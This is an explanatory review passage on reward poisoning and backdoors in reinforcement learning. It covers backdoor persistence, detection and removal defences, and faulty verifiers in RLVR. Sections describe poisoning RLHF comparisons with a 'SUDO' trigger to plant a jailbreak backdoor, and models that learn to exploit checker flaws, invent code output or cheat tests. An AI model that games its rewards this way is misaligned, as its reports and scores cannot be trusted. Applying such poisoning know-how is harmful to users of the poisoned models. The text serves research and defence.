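Clean training can leave a backdoor in place because clean data contain no triggered observations, so the agent gets no reward signal to correct its response to the trigger. An agent that stores its values in a table would never update the poisoned entries, so it would keep the backdoor however long it trained. A neural network may slowly lose the backdoor, because updates on ordinary states also change the weights that produce it.

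Ma and colleagues trained backdoored agents without poison for another 1 million steps in Acrobot and 5 million in Pendulum. The attack success rate gradually fell, but the backdoor did not disappear. Normal performance hardly changed, so a developer watching the score would not have noticed the backdoor or that it had weakened. They also tried varying the learning rate during clean training, a technique borrowed from image classification, but this reduced attack success even less and seriously harmed normal performance.

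This directly tests recovery after an attack, where recovery means that the agent behaves normally when the trigger appears, rather than that its score improves. The test covers only two small tasks, and longer training might have removed more of the backdoor. *BAFFLE* found that backdoors survived clean fine-tuning, but this result has a similar limit because the fine-tuning lasted only a tenth as long as the original training.

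Backdoors can also survive in competitive games. In *BACKDOORL* (2021), a particular sequence of moves by the opponent triggers the agent to start playing to lose. According to *PolicyCleanse* (2022), the fine-tuning tried in that work did not remove all of the triggered behaviour.

### Detection and removal

Many detection methods come from image classification and work poorly on agents. Kiourti and colleagues tried activation clustering, which groups a network's internal responses in the hope that poisoned inputs will form their own group. It did not detect their backdoor, and it grouped poisoned frames with clean ones even when the poisoned frames made up 10% of the sample. One likely explanation is that an agent may choose the same action for different reasons, so its clean frames already form more than one group.

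Neural Cleanse, which looks for a small pattern that forces a particular output, did better. In Breakout, it found a patch close to the real trigger when the backdoor caused one fixed action. It failed when the trigger caused random actions, because the trigger didn't force any single output.

Another defence, state sanitisation, tries to filter the trigger out of observations while the agent runs by keeping only patterns that are common in a set of clean observations. When Rathbun and colleagues tested it against Q-Incept in Q\*bert, it cut attack success to 18% while the agent still scored well. They then considered an attacker who knew about the filter and trained the agent to respond to whatever was left of the trigger after filtering. No filter setting could stop this attack without ruining the agent's play. They argue that BIRD, a defence that fine-tunes the agent's network to suppress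 the backdoor, has similar weaknesses, but their experiment covers only sanitisation.

Defenders can also search for behaviour that makes the agent fail. *PolicyCleanse* trains an opponent to lower the agent's reward, then fine-tunes the agent against the triggers this reveals. *Plan2Cleanse* (Chen, Chin and colleagues, 2026) replaces the trained opponent with a tree search, which simulates many sequences of moves and explores the most damaging ones further. The search requires neither the agent's weights nor clean training data. In a contest between simulated humanoids, it found triggers more than 99% of the time.

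*Plan2Cleanse* then defends the agent without changing its weights. When an opponent's move resembles a known trigger, the program simulates several responses and picks the one with the best predicted result. This raised the humanoid's win rate from 35% to 53%. However, the backdoor is still in the network, and the program guards only against triggers the search has found.

The method also needs a reasonably accurate simulator, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the search can miss rare triggers. By default it searches for a drop in reward, so it could miss a harmful action that barely lowers the agent's reward, unless the defender specifies that harm separately. An ordinary weakness in the agent's play could also look like a backdoor.

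Evidence for some removal methods is uncertain. SHINE reconstructs the trigger and retrains the agent to ignore it, but Chen and colleagues could not reproduce its published results on Atari games, even with the official code and help from SHINE's first author. Vyas and colleagues report that their weight-editing attack evades both SHINE and BIRD.

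## Does the same hold for language models trained by reinforcement learning?

It mostly does. Flipping a language model's rewards at random slows its learning but often does limited damage until nearly half of the rewards are false. Errors that favour particular responses can do far more harm, even if they are rare at first, because the model may learn to produce those responses. Such errors can occur without an attacker, and most of the research is about faulty reward systems rather than deliberate poisoning.

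### How rewards reach a language model

In reinforcement learning for language models, the prompt serves as the state and the response as the action. The model usually receives a single reward for the whole response.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses before the reinforcement learning begins. Developers use the comparisons to train a second network, the reward model, to give the preferred response a higher score. The language model then learns to earn high scores, usually with PPO and a penalty for moving too far from its starting point. A dishonest annotator can mislabel comparisons, and the reward model may then give wrong scores to every response that resembles the mislabelled ones, so a few hundred false labels can affect many more rewards.

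In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program checks each response, for example by comparing the final answer with an answer key or by running code against tests. It gives a reward of 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. Many developers use an algorithm called GRPO, which samples a group of responses to the same prompt and compares them:

advantage = (reward − group average) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

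If one of four responses passes, its advantage is 1.73 and each of the others gets −0.58. *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies by Gupta and Joshi (2026), lists four sources of error. The answer key may be wrong, the program may misread the response or misjudge it, or the model may be able to tamper with the program. A checker makes a false-negative error when it rejects a correct response and a false-positive error when it accepts an incorrect one. On MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, one rule-based checker had a false-negative rate of 10.4% and no false positives. A language model used as the checker had a false-negative rate of 16.2% and a false-positive rate of 33.6%.

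### Why random flips mostly slow learning

Suppose an attacker flips each reward with probability p. A correct response then earns 1 − p on average and an incorrect one earns p, so the difference between them shrinks from 1 to

(1 − p) − p = 1 − 2p

As in the two-action example, this factor reaches zero at p = 0.5 and is negative above it.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, extend this to checkers that make the two kinds of error at different rates. The factor becomes

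J = 1 − false-negative rate − false-positive rate

In the mathematical model of GRPO, accuracy rises if J is above zero, drifts at zero and collapses below it. An experiment that trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small model from Alibaba's Qwen family, to write Python code confirmed the change of direction at J = 0. This is a phase transition in the strict sense, which the experiments on deep Q-networks did not establish.

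The model also predicts that noise affects only the speed of learning, as long as J is positive. But training runs are finite, so a slower learner may end with a lower score. Gupta and Joshi report that at J = 0.3 the Python models scored 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives, compared with 20.8 without errors. J therefore doesn't fully determine the effect of errors, since false positives lowered the score more at the same value.

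The effect also depends on whether the flips hit a whole group or single responses. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, point out that flipping every reward in a group reverses the sign of every advantage. If each group is flipped with probability p, the average advantage is exactly 1 − 2p times the true one, so at p = 0.4 the correct response in the example above gets 0.35 on average instead of 1.73. If all four responses are wrong, flipping the whole group still gives four equal rewards, and the model learns nothing from them. Single flips are also worse in this case, because flipping one reward gives that wrong response an advantage of 1.73.

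The table compares their results with those of Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), who flipped all the rewards for a question together in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*. MBPP is a set of short Python exercises, and GPQA contains graduate-level science questions.

| Model and test | Rewards flipped | Before training | Clean rewards | Flipped rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH-500 | 40%, by question | 5% | 75.9% | 72.0% |
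| Qwen3 8B, MBPP | 10%, by group | 48.7% | 89.0% | 88.4% |
| Qwen3 8B, MBPP | 30%, by group | 48.7% | 89.0% | 87.0% |
| Qwen3 8B, MBPP | 10%, by response | 48.7% | 90.0% | 86.4% |
| Qwen3 8B, GPQA | 30%, by group | 54.0% | 60.0% | 60.3% |

The MBPP results for flipping whole groups are averages of two late evaluations, while the other trained models' scores are their best. Lv and colleagues expected flipping single responses to have little effect, so they had not tried it. On MBPP, it did more damage than flipping whole groups, although this result comes from only two runs.

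High flip rates did harm these models. Qwen2.5-7B failed to learn at 50% flips, as the formula predicts, and Qwen3 8B did much worse at 40% and above. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30%, where the formula predicts only slower learning. Small differences in the table are uncertain. When Plesner and colleagues flipped 20% of groups, the 95% confidence interval ran from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

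The MATH-500 result is weaker evidence of robustness than it looks, because much of the improvement did not depend on correct rewards. In another experiment, Lv and colleagues rewarded Qwen2.5-7B for using phrases such as "First I need to", without checking its answers. Its accuracy still peaked at 70.2%, before overlong reasoning lowered it. Checking the answers therefore raised peak accuracy by about 5.6 points, and flipping 40% of the rewards removed 3.8 of those points.

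### Can a model learn from random rewards?

Random rewards can improve a language model even though they carry no information about correctness (J = 0). In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on random rewards, and its MATH-500 accuracy rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 for true rewards. Random rewards often failed to help models from two other families, Llama3 and OLMo2.

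They attribute the gain to clipping, which limits how far one round of training can change a probability. Suppose the model gives a word a probability of 0.85 and the limit is 20%. The lower bound is 0.68 and the upper bound is 1.02, which no probability can reach. If random updates push the probability below 0.68, clipping blocks further decreases but still allows increases. The upper bound never takes effect, so likely words tend to become more likely. In Qwen2.5-Math, this strengthened a habit of writing computer code as a way of reasoning, without running it. The share of responses containing such code rose from 65% to over 90%.

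Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, argue that the training mainly brought out answers the model had memorised. (This is a different Wu group from the one that studied attacks on environment dynamics.) Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word 54.6% of the time. Llama-3.1-8B did so 3.8% of the time, and neither did so on a benchmark released after the Qwen model. When they trained the Qwen model on newly generated arithmetic problems, correct rewards improved it steadily, random rewards gave no reliable gain, and inverted rewards quickly ruined its performance.

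This is good evidence that the MATH-500 gains overstate what random rewards can teach, but it does not isolate memorisation as the cause. The new problems were also hard, and the model typically gave its chosen words a probability of about 0.5. According to the group's own analysis, clipping has little effect on words with that probability, whether or not the model has seen the problem before.

Later papers disagree about what causes these gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) traces them to particular layers that it links to memorised answers. But it treats a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards, which partly assumes the conclusion. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) used training data that probably did not overlap with Qwen2.5-Math's. According to Gupta and Joshi, it also found gains in other model families and calculated that the clipping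 effect is too small to explain them. They consider the question open. Under each explanation, a model's score on a familiar benchmark can rise even when its rewards are worthless, which makes poisoning harder to detect.

### Wrong answers in the answer key

Plesner and colleagues drew new random flips each time the model was given a problem, so the errors tended to average out. Errors from a wrong answer key are different because the key rewards the same wrong answer every time.

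Shao's group had also reported large gains from training on answer keys that contained only wrong answers. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, rechecked those keys and removed 16.4% of the entries, most of which were correct. Some problems had several valid answers, and in others the checker had failed to match an equivalent form. Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 9.0 points lower on MATH-500 when trained on the remaining 12,769 wrong answers than when trained on correct ones. The average loss over five mathematics tests grew from 1.5 points with 10% wrong answers to 9.8 points with 100%.

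The model trained only on wrong answers did about as well as one rewarded only for putting its answer in the required format. It beat the untrained model when each had one attempt at a problem, so correct answers hidden in the answer key do not fully explain the earlier gains. With several attempts at each problem, it solved fewer than the untrained model.

Zhu and Kang also tested errors that people had made. They checked 600 examples from a dataset for turning questions into database queries and corrected 62% of them. Five models trained on the original version were 5% to 12% less accurate than the same models trained on the corrected one.

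### Errors that a model can learn to exploit

During training, a model can make a rare false positive common. Suppose an otherwise accurate checker also accepts any response that contains a certain word, and 2% of responses contain it at first. The false-positive rate is about 2%, so J is close to 1. But responses with the word always pass, so training makes them more frequent. Once every response contains the word, the checker accepts every response and J is zero.

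Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, tested this with OLMo3-7B and Qwen3-1.7B on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They knew the correct answers, so they could add one kind of error at a time and track both the reward and the true accuracy. They found three patterns:

- **Delay.** When the checker rejected correct answers in a common mathematical format, the models learned to avoid the format and eventually did almost as well as with a perfect checker. Moderate random noise had a similar effect.
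- **Plateau.** When the checker accepted answers that were nearly right, almost every response passed by about step 50. The models then had little reason to become more accurate.
- **Collapse.** When the checker accepted any response with the word "python", accuracy fell almost to zero.

The choice of word greatly affected final accuracy, which Gupta and Joshi give as 0.6% with "python" and 64.3% with "Certainly", compared with 85.6% with a perfect checker. Models that learned to begin with "Certainly" mostly went on to do the sum properly. Those rewarded for "python" wrote code that they could not run and made up its output. Models did not learn to use a trigger that worked only half the time, because it gave too little advantage over honest answers.

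The attacks by Xu and colleagues on game and robot agents worked in a similar way. False rewards tied to particular actions did far more damage than the same number given at random times. In language model training, the model itself finds the responses that are falsely rewarded, and ordinary checkers can be faulty enough for this to happen. Gupta and Joshi review one study in which a language model acted as the judge and tended to approve stock openings. After training, 94% of responses consisted of the phrase "Thought Process:". In another study, five of ten runs on mathematics problems collapsed, mostly into empty responses that the judge accepted.

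False positives are much less harmful when the model can't exploit them. Incomplete tests for MBPP raised the training reward by 8.4 points, but accuracy on new problems hardly changed.

Poisoned data introduced before reinforcement learning can also make exploitation more likely. In one experiment in the survey, six models first learned from example solutions, 1.2% of which cheated the tests. Two of the models, both Qwen, began to cheat within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and their true performance collapsed.

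Most of this evidence comes from a narrow range of models. Of the 46 studies in the survey that train a model, 44 use one from the Qwen family. Few of the models have more than 32 billion parameters, and most of the tasks are mathematical.

### Backdoors from poisoned human feedback

When a language model is trained with human feedback, an attacker has to corrupt first the reward model and then the language model that learns from it. Rando and Tramèr (2023) tested this in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, using a public set of comparisons in which people had chosen the less harmful of two responses. For a share of the comparisons, they added a trigger, the word "SUDO", to the prompt and swapped the labels so that the more harmful response was marked as preferred. The aim was a backdoor like those in game-playing agents, so that the language model would refuse harmful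 requests as usual but comply with any that contained the trigger.

The table shows results for LLaMA-2 models with 7 billion parameters. Accuracy is how often the reward model scored the safe response above the harmful one, so a value below 50% means it usually scored the harmful one higher.

| Comparisons poisoned | Reward model accuracy, no trigger | Reward model accuracy, with trigger | Backdoor in the language model |
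|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.1% | 73.3% | No |
| 1% | 74.6% | 42.3% | No |
| 3% | 74.1% | 38.2% | Only after a second pass of PPO |
| 4% | 74.0% | 30.4% | No |
| 5% | 74.4% | 28.2% | Yes |
| 10% | 74.1% | 27.2% | Yes, and stronger |

Poisoning even 0.5% of the data, or 212 comparisons, cut the reward model's accuracy to 42.5% when the trigger was present. Planting the backdoor in the language model took about ten times as much poisoned data, or about 5%, and the threshold was about the same for a model with 13 billion parameters. An attacker who poisoned only prompts about murder succeeded with 3%, but the backdoor worked poorly on other topics.

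One reason for the difference is that the attacker controls neither the responses the language model generates during PPO nor the scores they receive. If a model that has learned to refuse never generates a harmful response, it never receives the higher score that the reward model would give that response. Poisoning more of the data widens this gap in scores and puts the trigger in more training prompts.

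The 5% figure depends on the set-up. Nobody checked the labels for sabotage, and PPO reused the comparison prompts, including those with the trigger. Without that reuse, the trigger would not have appeared in the language model's prompts during reinforcement learning. But the comparisons came from an existing dataset, so the attacker could not choose prompts to suit the model under attack. Rando and Tramèr think 5% may be impractical for a real attacker, but the second pass of PPO shows that the threshold also depends on how long training lasts.

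### What if the errors vary or stop?

In one experiment, Egashira's group sometimes replaced the faulty checker with a perfect one during training. As Gupta and Joshi describe it, using the perfect checker on every tenth step was enough to turn a plateau into a delay. Preventing a collapse took a perfect checker on every second step, and even then the model kept producing the trigger. Because the checker's errors returned between the clean steps, the experiment measured performance under corruption and didn't test whether the model recovers once corruption ends.

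The equations of Rad and colleagues suggest what recovery might look like. They allow the error rates to change over time, and learning always moves in the direction set by the current value of J. If the checker becomes perfect, a model that still gets some answers right should therefore recover. The time it needs to reach 50% accuracy is proportional to

(2b − 1) / √(b(1 − b))

where b is the share of wrong responses when the errors stop. This gives 2.7 for a model that is right 10% of the time, 9.8 for 1% and 31.6 for 0.1%. A model that is never right does not recover at all, because there is no correct response to reward.

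Recovery could be slower than these figures suggest, because GRPO learns from small groups of responses. The runs by Egashira and colleagues used four responses per question. At the 0.6% accuracy left by the "python" trigger, only about 2.4% of groups would contain a correct response if every question were equally likely to get one. When all four responses are wrong, a perfect checker gives them equal rewards and the model learns nothing from that group. Even with accurate rewards, the model would rarely produce a response that earned one, like a game agent that has stopped exploring.

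## Can a learner be built to withstand corruption?

A learner can be built to withstand corruption, within limits. For problems small enough for the learner's values to fit in a table, researchers have proved that some algorithms lose little reward if the total corruption is small compared with the length of training, regardless of when the attacker strikes. Defences for deep networks are supported mainly by experiments, and some fail against an attacker who knows how they work.

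### Guarantees based on total corruption

The guarantees limit an agent's regret. Over T episodes,

Regret = sum over all episodes of (value of the best policy − value of the policy used)

The values here are the true ones, whatever rewards the agent received. The limit depends on the total corruption

C = c₁ + c₂ + … + c_T

where c_t is the amount of corruption in episode t. In earlier sections C counted corrupted steps, but here it covers whole episodes.

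Lykouris, Simchowitz and colleagues (2019), in *Corruption-robust exploration in episodic reinforcement learning*, gave the first such guarantee for agents that learn only from their own actions while an attacker corrupts both rewards and transitions. Each corrupted episode adds 1 to their C, however small the change. Later work adds up the sizes of the changes instead. This includes Chen, Du and Jamieson (2021), in *Improved Corruption Robust Algorithms for Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, and Wei, Dann and Zimmert (2021), in *A Model Selection Approach for Corruption Robust Reinforcement Learning*. (This Chen group is not the one that developed *Plan2Cleanse*.)

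The table compares the three for a million episodes, each with a total reward between 0 and 1, so regret cannot exceed a million. It counts each corrupted episode as 1 and leaves out constants, logarithms and factors that depend on the size of the problem.

| Guarantee | Regret grows as | C = 10 | C = 1,000 | C = 200,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lykouris and colleagues | (1 + C)√T + C² | 11,100 | No useful limit | No useful limit |
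| Chen and colleagues | √T + C² | 1,100 | No useful limit | No useful limit |
| Wei and colleagues | √T + C | 1,010 | 2,000 | 201,000 |

The √T term is the loss from learning without an attacker, here 1,000. In the third guarantee, a C of 1,000 adds another 1,000, so the limit on average loss is 0.002 per episode. If the attacker corrupts 20% of episodes, C is 200,000 and the limit rises to 0.2 per episode. The full formula also multiplies C by the numbers of states and actions. With 10 states and 4 actions, the limit on total loss at this level of corruption would be above a million, which even the worst agent would stay within.

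No algorithm can avoid the added C, because an attacker can fill C episodes with data that reveal nothing about the task, leaving the agent to guess. *Online Learning in MDPs with Partially Adversarial Transitions and Losses* (2026) cites a proof that regret of order √T + C is the best possible when both rewards and transitions may be false. The C² in the bound by Chen and colleagues comes from false transitions. If only the rewards are false and the attacker must act before seeing the agent's policy, their bound also grows in proportion to C.

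Corruption increases regret more for agents that generalise between states. Wei and colleagues show that simple extensions of standard linear algorithms can have regret of order √(CT). With C = 1,000 and T = 1,000,000, √(CT) is about 31,600, while √T + C is 2,000. They also give a method that restores the √T + C bound for linear problems, but it requires too much computation to be practical.

For linear bandits with d features, regret of order d√T + dC is unavoidable, and *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions* (2026) comes close to this even when the true rewards change over time. For agents that learn after each episode what every action would have earned, *Policy Optimization Achieves Data-Dependent Regret Bounds in MDPs with Unknown Transitions* (2026) proves that regret is at most about U + √(UC), where U shrinks as the smallest action gap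 grows. If U is 1,000, a C of 200,000 adds only about 14,100 to this limit. But guarantees of this form usually measure regret in the corrupted rewards. When Wei and colleagues restate an earlier one in true rewards, C is again added in full.

### Learning without knowing C

An agent could allow for corruption if it knew C, the most an attacker can change an action's rewards in total. If C is 1,000, the attack can shift the action's average reward over 10,000 tries by at most 0.1. The agent can add 0.1 to its margin of error to avoid rejecting a good action too soon. In practice, the agent doesn't know C. If it allows for too little corruption, the attacker can mislead it, and if it allows for too much, it learns slowly.

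Wei and colleagues solve this by running several learners that allow for different amounts of corruption. With a million episodes, the least cautious learner allows for a total corruption of about 1,000, the next for 2,000, then 4,000 and so on.

1. Before each episode, the algorithm picks one learner at random. It picks the least cautious about half the time, the next a quarter of the time, the next an eighth, and so on.
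2. A learner that plays an eighth of the episodes meets only about an eighth of the corruption. The learner that allows for 4,000 in total therefore has to tolerate only about 500 itself, and the same is true of the others.
3. The algorithm compares the learners' rewards, adjusted for how often each has played. If a less cautious learner does clearly worse than a more cautious one, it has probably underestimated the corruption.
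4. The algorithm then drops the least cautious learner and starts again with the rest.

The attacker may know all of this and react to everything that has happened so far, but it must choose its corruption before the algorithm picks a learner. It therefore cannot save its corruption for when the least cautious learner is picked.

Chen and colleagues instead have the agent keep trying every policy, but less often the worse it looks. A policy that looks 0.5 worse than the best gets about a quarter as many tries as one that looks 0.25 worse. If early corruption made a good policy look bad, later tries can correct the mistake. But the method treats every policy as a separate option. With 10 states, 4 actions and 10 steps per episode, there are 4¹⁰⁰ policies, far too many for any computer to list.

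Sasnauskas, Yalın and Radanović (2026), in *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks*, note that the literature on algorithms designed to withstand corruption usually offers neither practical implementations nor experiments.

### Why the timing of the attack drops out

C is a sum, so a thousand corrupted episodes give the same C whether they come at the start of training, at the end or scattered throughout. The actual damage can depend heavily on their timing, and the proof has to cover the most harmful arrangement.

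These guarantees also imply recovery after an attack. Suppose an attacker corrupts the first 1,000 of a million episodes and then stops. Ignoring constants, the agent's regret over all of training is at most about 2,000. If its damaged policy adds 0.5 regret per episode, the agent can follow that policy for at most 4,000 episodes in total. Active arm elimination, which permanently drops actions, might never recover from a similar attack.

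An agent may still learn when C is large. If an attacker flips a random 20% of rewards, C grows with training time and the guarantee soon becomes useless. Yet in the two-action example, random flips at this rate leave the better action ahead, so the agent can still learn to prefer it. The guarantee is more pessimistic because it must also cover an attacker who applies the same total corruption to the best action alone.

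### How thoroughly have practical defences been tested?

Under certain assumptions, several defences can cope with a constant share of false data. The table shows whether their proofs or tests cover an attacker who knows about the defence, and an attack that changes over time.

| Defence | Attacker who knows the defence | Attack that starts, stops or changes |
|---|---|---|
| Medians and trimmed averages | Covered by proof, if the attacker cannot choose which steps to corrupt | False rewards may change, but not the attack probability |
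| Filtered policy gradients | Covered by proof; tests varied only the attack's size | Covered by proof on average over training; not tested |
| Reward clipping with an outlier filter | Not tested | Tested on an attack that depends on recent performance |
| Planning for the worst true reward | Not covered | Not covered; the false rewards are fixed |
| Certificates for offline data | Covered up to a stated number of false records | Does not apply to a fixed dataset |
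| Defences against false observations | A new attack broke those it was tested on | Tested after training, not during it |
| Adversarially trained in-context learners | Tested, with mixed results | False rewards adapted, but the attack probability stayed the same |

### Correcting and filtering rewards

The simplest case to correct is an attacker who flips the sign of each reward with the same probability p. If p = 0.2, a true reward of 1 averages 0.6, and dividing by 1 − 2p restores the average to 1. In a task with fixed rewards, a developer could estimate p by counting how often the same action in the same state gets the less common reward. But the correction fails if the attacker flips only the better action's rewards, because dividing every action's rewards by the same number doesn't change which action has the higher average.

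Corrupted rewards distort a median less easily than an average. Flipping 40% of the better action's rewards in the two-action example pulls their average below the worse action's, but 60% of the recorded rewards are still 1, so their median is also 1. Maity and Mitra (2025) build this idea into Q-learning in *Corruption-Tolerant Asynchronous Q-learning with Near-Optimal Rates*. They assume that each reward is false with a constant probability p below one half, and that a false reward can have any value. If the true rewards never vary, the median recovers them exactly once the agent has enough data.

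If true rewards are noisy, the median may differ from the average, so they use a trimmed average. For each state and action, the agent splits its recorded rewards into two halves. It uses the first half to set cut-offs for extreme values, then averages the rewards in the second half that fall between the cut-offs. It also replaces the result with zero if it lies outside a plausible range. The final error in the action values has a part of order

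σ√p / (1 − γ)

that more data cannot remove, where σ is the typical spread of the true rewards. The size of the false rewards does not affect it.

An example shows why no method can do better. Suppose one action gives a reward of 10 on 1% of tries and 0 otherwise, so its average is 0.1. Another action always gives 0, but an attacker reports a reward of 10 on 1% of tries. The two produce identical data, so the agent can't tell whether the true average is 0.1 or 0. The spread σ of the first action's rewards is about 1 and p is 0.01, so σ√p is about 0.1, which matches the difference between the averages.

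The method requires the agent to know an upper limit on p and to keep trying every action, and its guarantee weakens as the rarest state-action pair becomes rarer. The guarantee doesn't cover an attacker who chooses when to attack, although a median could still help. After 1,000 consecutive false rewards for the better action, the median is right again after 1,001 true ones, while a plain average needs more than 3,000.

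An experiment by Sasnauskas and colleagues suggests that trimming gives little protection in short runs. They gave bandit algorithms five actions and 500 steps, and trained an attacker against each algorithm to corrupt 40% of rewards. Under attack, the standard UCB algorithm had a regret of 88.1, and a version that used trimmed averages had a regret of 82.5. Without an attack, both had a regret of about 16.

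### Filtering whole episodes

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) apply a filter to policy-gradient learning in *Robust Policy Gradient against Strong Data Corruption*. They assume an attacker who sees everything the agent does and can falsify any rewards and next states, but only in a fraction f of episodes.

A few huge false returns can reverse what such an agent learns. If 99 episodes return 1 and one returns −100, the average is −0.01, so good behaviour looks slightly bad. Each policy update uses a regression, which fits a formula to the returns from many episodes. The filter fits the formula to all the data and measures how strongly each data point pulls on the fit. It then finds the direction in which these pulls vary most, discards the points that pull hardest in that direction, and repeats until the variation looks normal.

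They tested the filter on six simulated robot tasks in which the attacker corrupted 1% of episodes. The attacker flipped the rewards and multiplied them by up to 64, choosing the multiplier that worked best against each learner. Without the filter, TRPO, the forerunner of PPO, failed completely on every task. With the filter, it did about as well as TRPO without an attack. With a multiplier of 100, the Half-Cheetah robot learned to run backwards under unfiltered TRPO but still learned to run forwards when the filter was added. Large false rewards were also the easiest for the filter to find.

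TRPO withstood small false rewards without a filter. On the Humanoid task, it coped with multipliers up to 4. This fits a proof by Zhang and colleagues that the natural policy gradient, a close relative of TRPO, has some inherent resistance to false rewards that stay within the normal range. Sasnauskas and colleagues found similar resistance in a small grid world, where the natural policy gradient scored 228.9 with 40% of rewards corrupted and 241.7 without an attack.

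The robot tests tuned only the size of the attack and did not include false returns designed to resemble genuine ones and get through the filter. The proof covers such attacks, but it allows a loss of order f^(1/4), which is about 0.32 at f = 0.01 before other factors. No algorithm can guarantee a loss below f / (2(1 − γ)). At f = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, that limit is 0.5 out of a possible 100, so the proven guarantee may be far weaker than the best possible one.

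The guarantee also applies to a policy picked at random from all those the agent learned during training, so a burst of corruption near the end could still ruin the final policy. It requires training episodes that start in a wide enough range of states, because the method does not explore by itself. Zhang and colleagues add that the filter needs a lot of memory and time for large networks.

### Clipping and outlier filters

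Tashman and Cherkaoui (2026), in *Trustworthy AI-Driven Dynamic Hybrid RIS*, tested a filter that needs less computation on a SAC agent that controls a simulated radio network. The agent adjusts a transmitter and a reflecting surface to send data faster. When the agent's recent rewards are high, an attacker flips the next reward or scales it down, so the attack pauses when performance drops and resumes when it recovers. Few other defences have been tested against this pattern.

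The defence clips each reward to between −2 and 2, then discards it if it differs from the average of recently accepted rewards by more than a limit of one or two standard deviations. When the attacker flipped rewards, the defended agent kept a higher and steadier data rate than the undefended one over ten runs.

The test of the defence covered only flipped rewards, which are easy to spot. If accepted rewards average 1 with a standard deviation of 0.2, a two-deviation filter accepts anything from 0.6 to 1.4. It rejects a flipped reward of −1 but accepts a reward scaled down from 1 to 0.7. In one of the paper's settings without the defence, scaling did more harm than flipping. An attacker who knew about the filter could also lower the rewards gradually, bringing down the running average. The filter depends on ten clean rewards at the start, so an attacker who is present from the first step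 could distort its baseline.

### Planning for the worst true reward

An agent may be able to infer something about the true rewards from the attacker's goal. *Defense Against Reward Poisoning Attacks in Reinforcement Learning* assumes that the attacker makes the smallest overall change to the rewards that makes a target policy better than every alternative by a set margin. The agent sees only the false rewards, works out which true rewards could have led to them, and chooses the policy with the best worst-case result across those possibilities.

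Suppose an agent has two actions with reported rewards of 0.6 and 0.5, and the attacker's margin is 0.1. The first action leads by exactly 0.1, which suggests that the attacker raised its reward and lowered the other's by the same amount, x. The true rewards are then 0.6 − x and 0.5 + x. Always choosing the first action could yield a very low reward if x is large. Always choosing the second guarantees at least 0.5, but choosing each half the time guarantees 0.55, because x cancels out. This is the best possible guarantee.

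In a larger example with four states, the best policy scored 0.34 under the true rewards, the attacker's target policy scored −0.42, and the defended agent scored 0.03. The defence removed about 60% of the loss. The agent can also calculate a minimum for its true score, because its policy always does at least as well under the true rewards as under the false ones.

All of this depends on the attacker making the smallest change to the rewards that achieves the attack's goal. The defence treats an action as suspicious only if it falls short by exactly the attacker's margin. An attacker who knew this could change the rewards slightly more, pushing different actions down by different margins so that most no longer looked suspicious. The method also assumes one fixed set of false rewards, so an attack that stops or changes during training would need a different analysis.

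### Certificates for offline data

A certificate is a proof that an agent's choice would stay the same even if an attacker had altered up to a stated number of training records. COPA produces certificates for offline reinforcement learning by adapting an approach from image classification. The developer divides the dataset into separate parts, trains a policy on each and lets the policies vote on every action.

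One defence splits the recorded runs of a task into 50 parts, trains a policy on each part, and has the policies vote on each action. Each run belongs to only one part, so an attacker who alters eight runs can change at most eight votes, even if the attacker knows exactly how the system works. If 34 policies choose to brake and 16 choose to accelerate, changing eight votes still leaves braking ahead by 26 to 24. However, each policy learns from only a fiftieth of the data, and where the vote is close, the guarantee covers few altered runs or none.

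*Multi-level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses differential privacy, which adds random noise during training to limit the influence of any single record. Tashman and Cherkaoui rate certified offline methods as very computationally intensive and difficult to add to existing systems.

### Defences against false observations

Since 2019, researchers have developed several ways to make agents resist false observations, including the penalty that Zhang, Chen and colleagues used for their robust Pong agent. Another method, WocaR-MDP, estimates the lowest reward that perturbations could cause and trains the agent to raise it. In alternating training, the agent and a learned attacker take turns training against each other. Other defences reconstruct the true state from a false observation using diffusion models, which are networks that generate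 images by removing noise step by step.

Sun, Liu and colleagues (a different group from the Sun group that studied distributional agents) argue in *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) that these defences work partly because the usual attacks are limited to small pixel changes. Such changes add noise to a street scene but leave the pedestrians where they are. Their attack, SHIFT, uses a diffusion model to generate a realistic scene that fits what the agent has already seen but leads the agent to choose a bad action. One version removes a pedestrian from a driving agent's view of a crossing. Another shows the agent a consistent but imaginary journey in which the car has already passed the crossing.

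The SHIFT attack reduced agents' rewards by more than 50% in various environments and broke every defence tested, including those based on diffusion. This shows that resistance to small pixel changes does not guarantee resistance to a false scene that looks real. However, the attacker knew the agent's policy and defences, could see the true state at every step, and had a clean copy of the environment to train on, and few real attackers would have all of this. The agents had also finished training, so the result does not show how well the defences would protect an agent that learns from false scenes.

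### Training an agent to learn under attack

Sasnauskas and colleagues train a network to learn despite false rewards, rather than designing a robust learning rule by hand. They start with a transformer, the type of network used in language models, that has already been trained on many related tasks. In a new task, its weights stay fixed, and it chooses each action based on the record of its past actions and rewards, called the context. This is in-context learning, and false rewards in the context can mislead the agent much as poisoned training data would.

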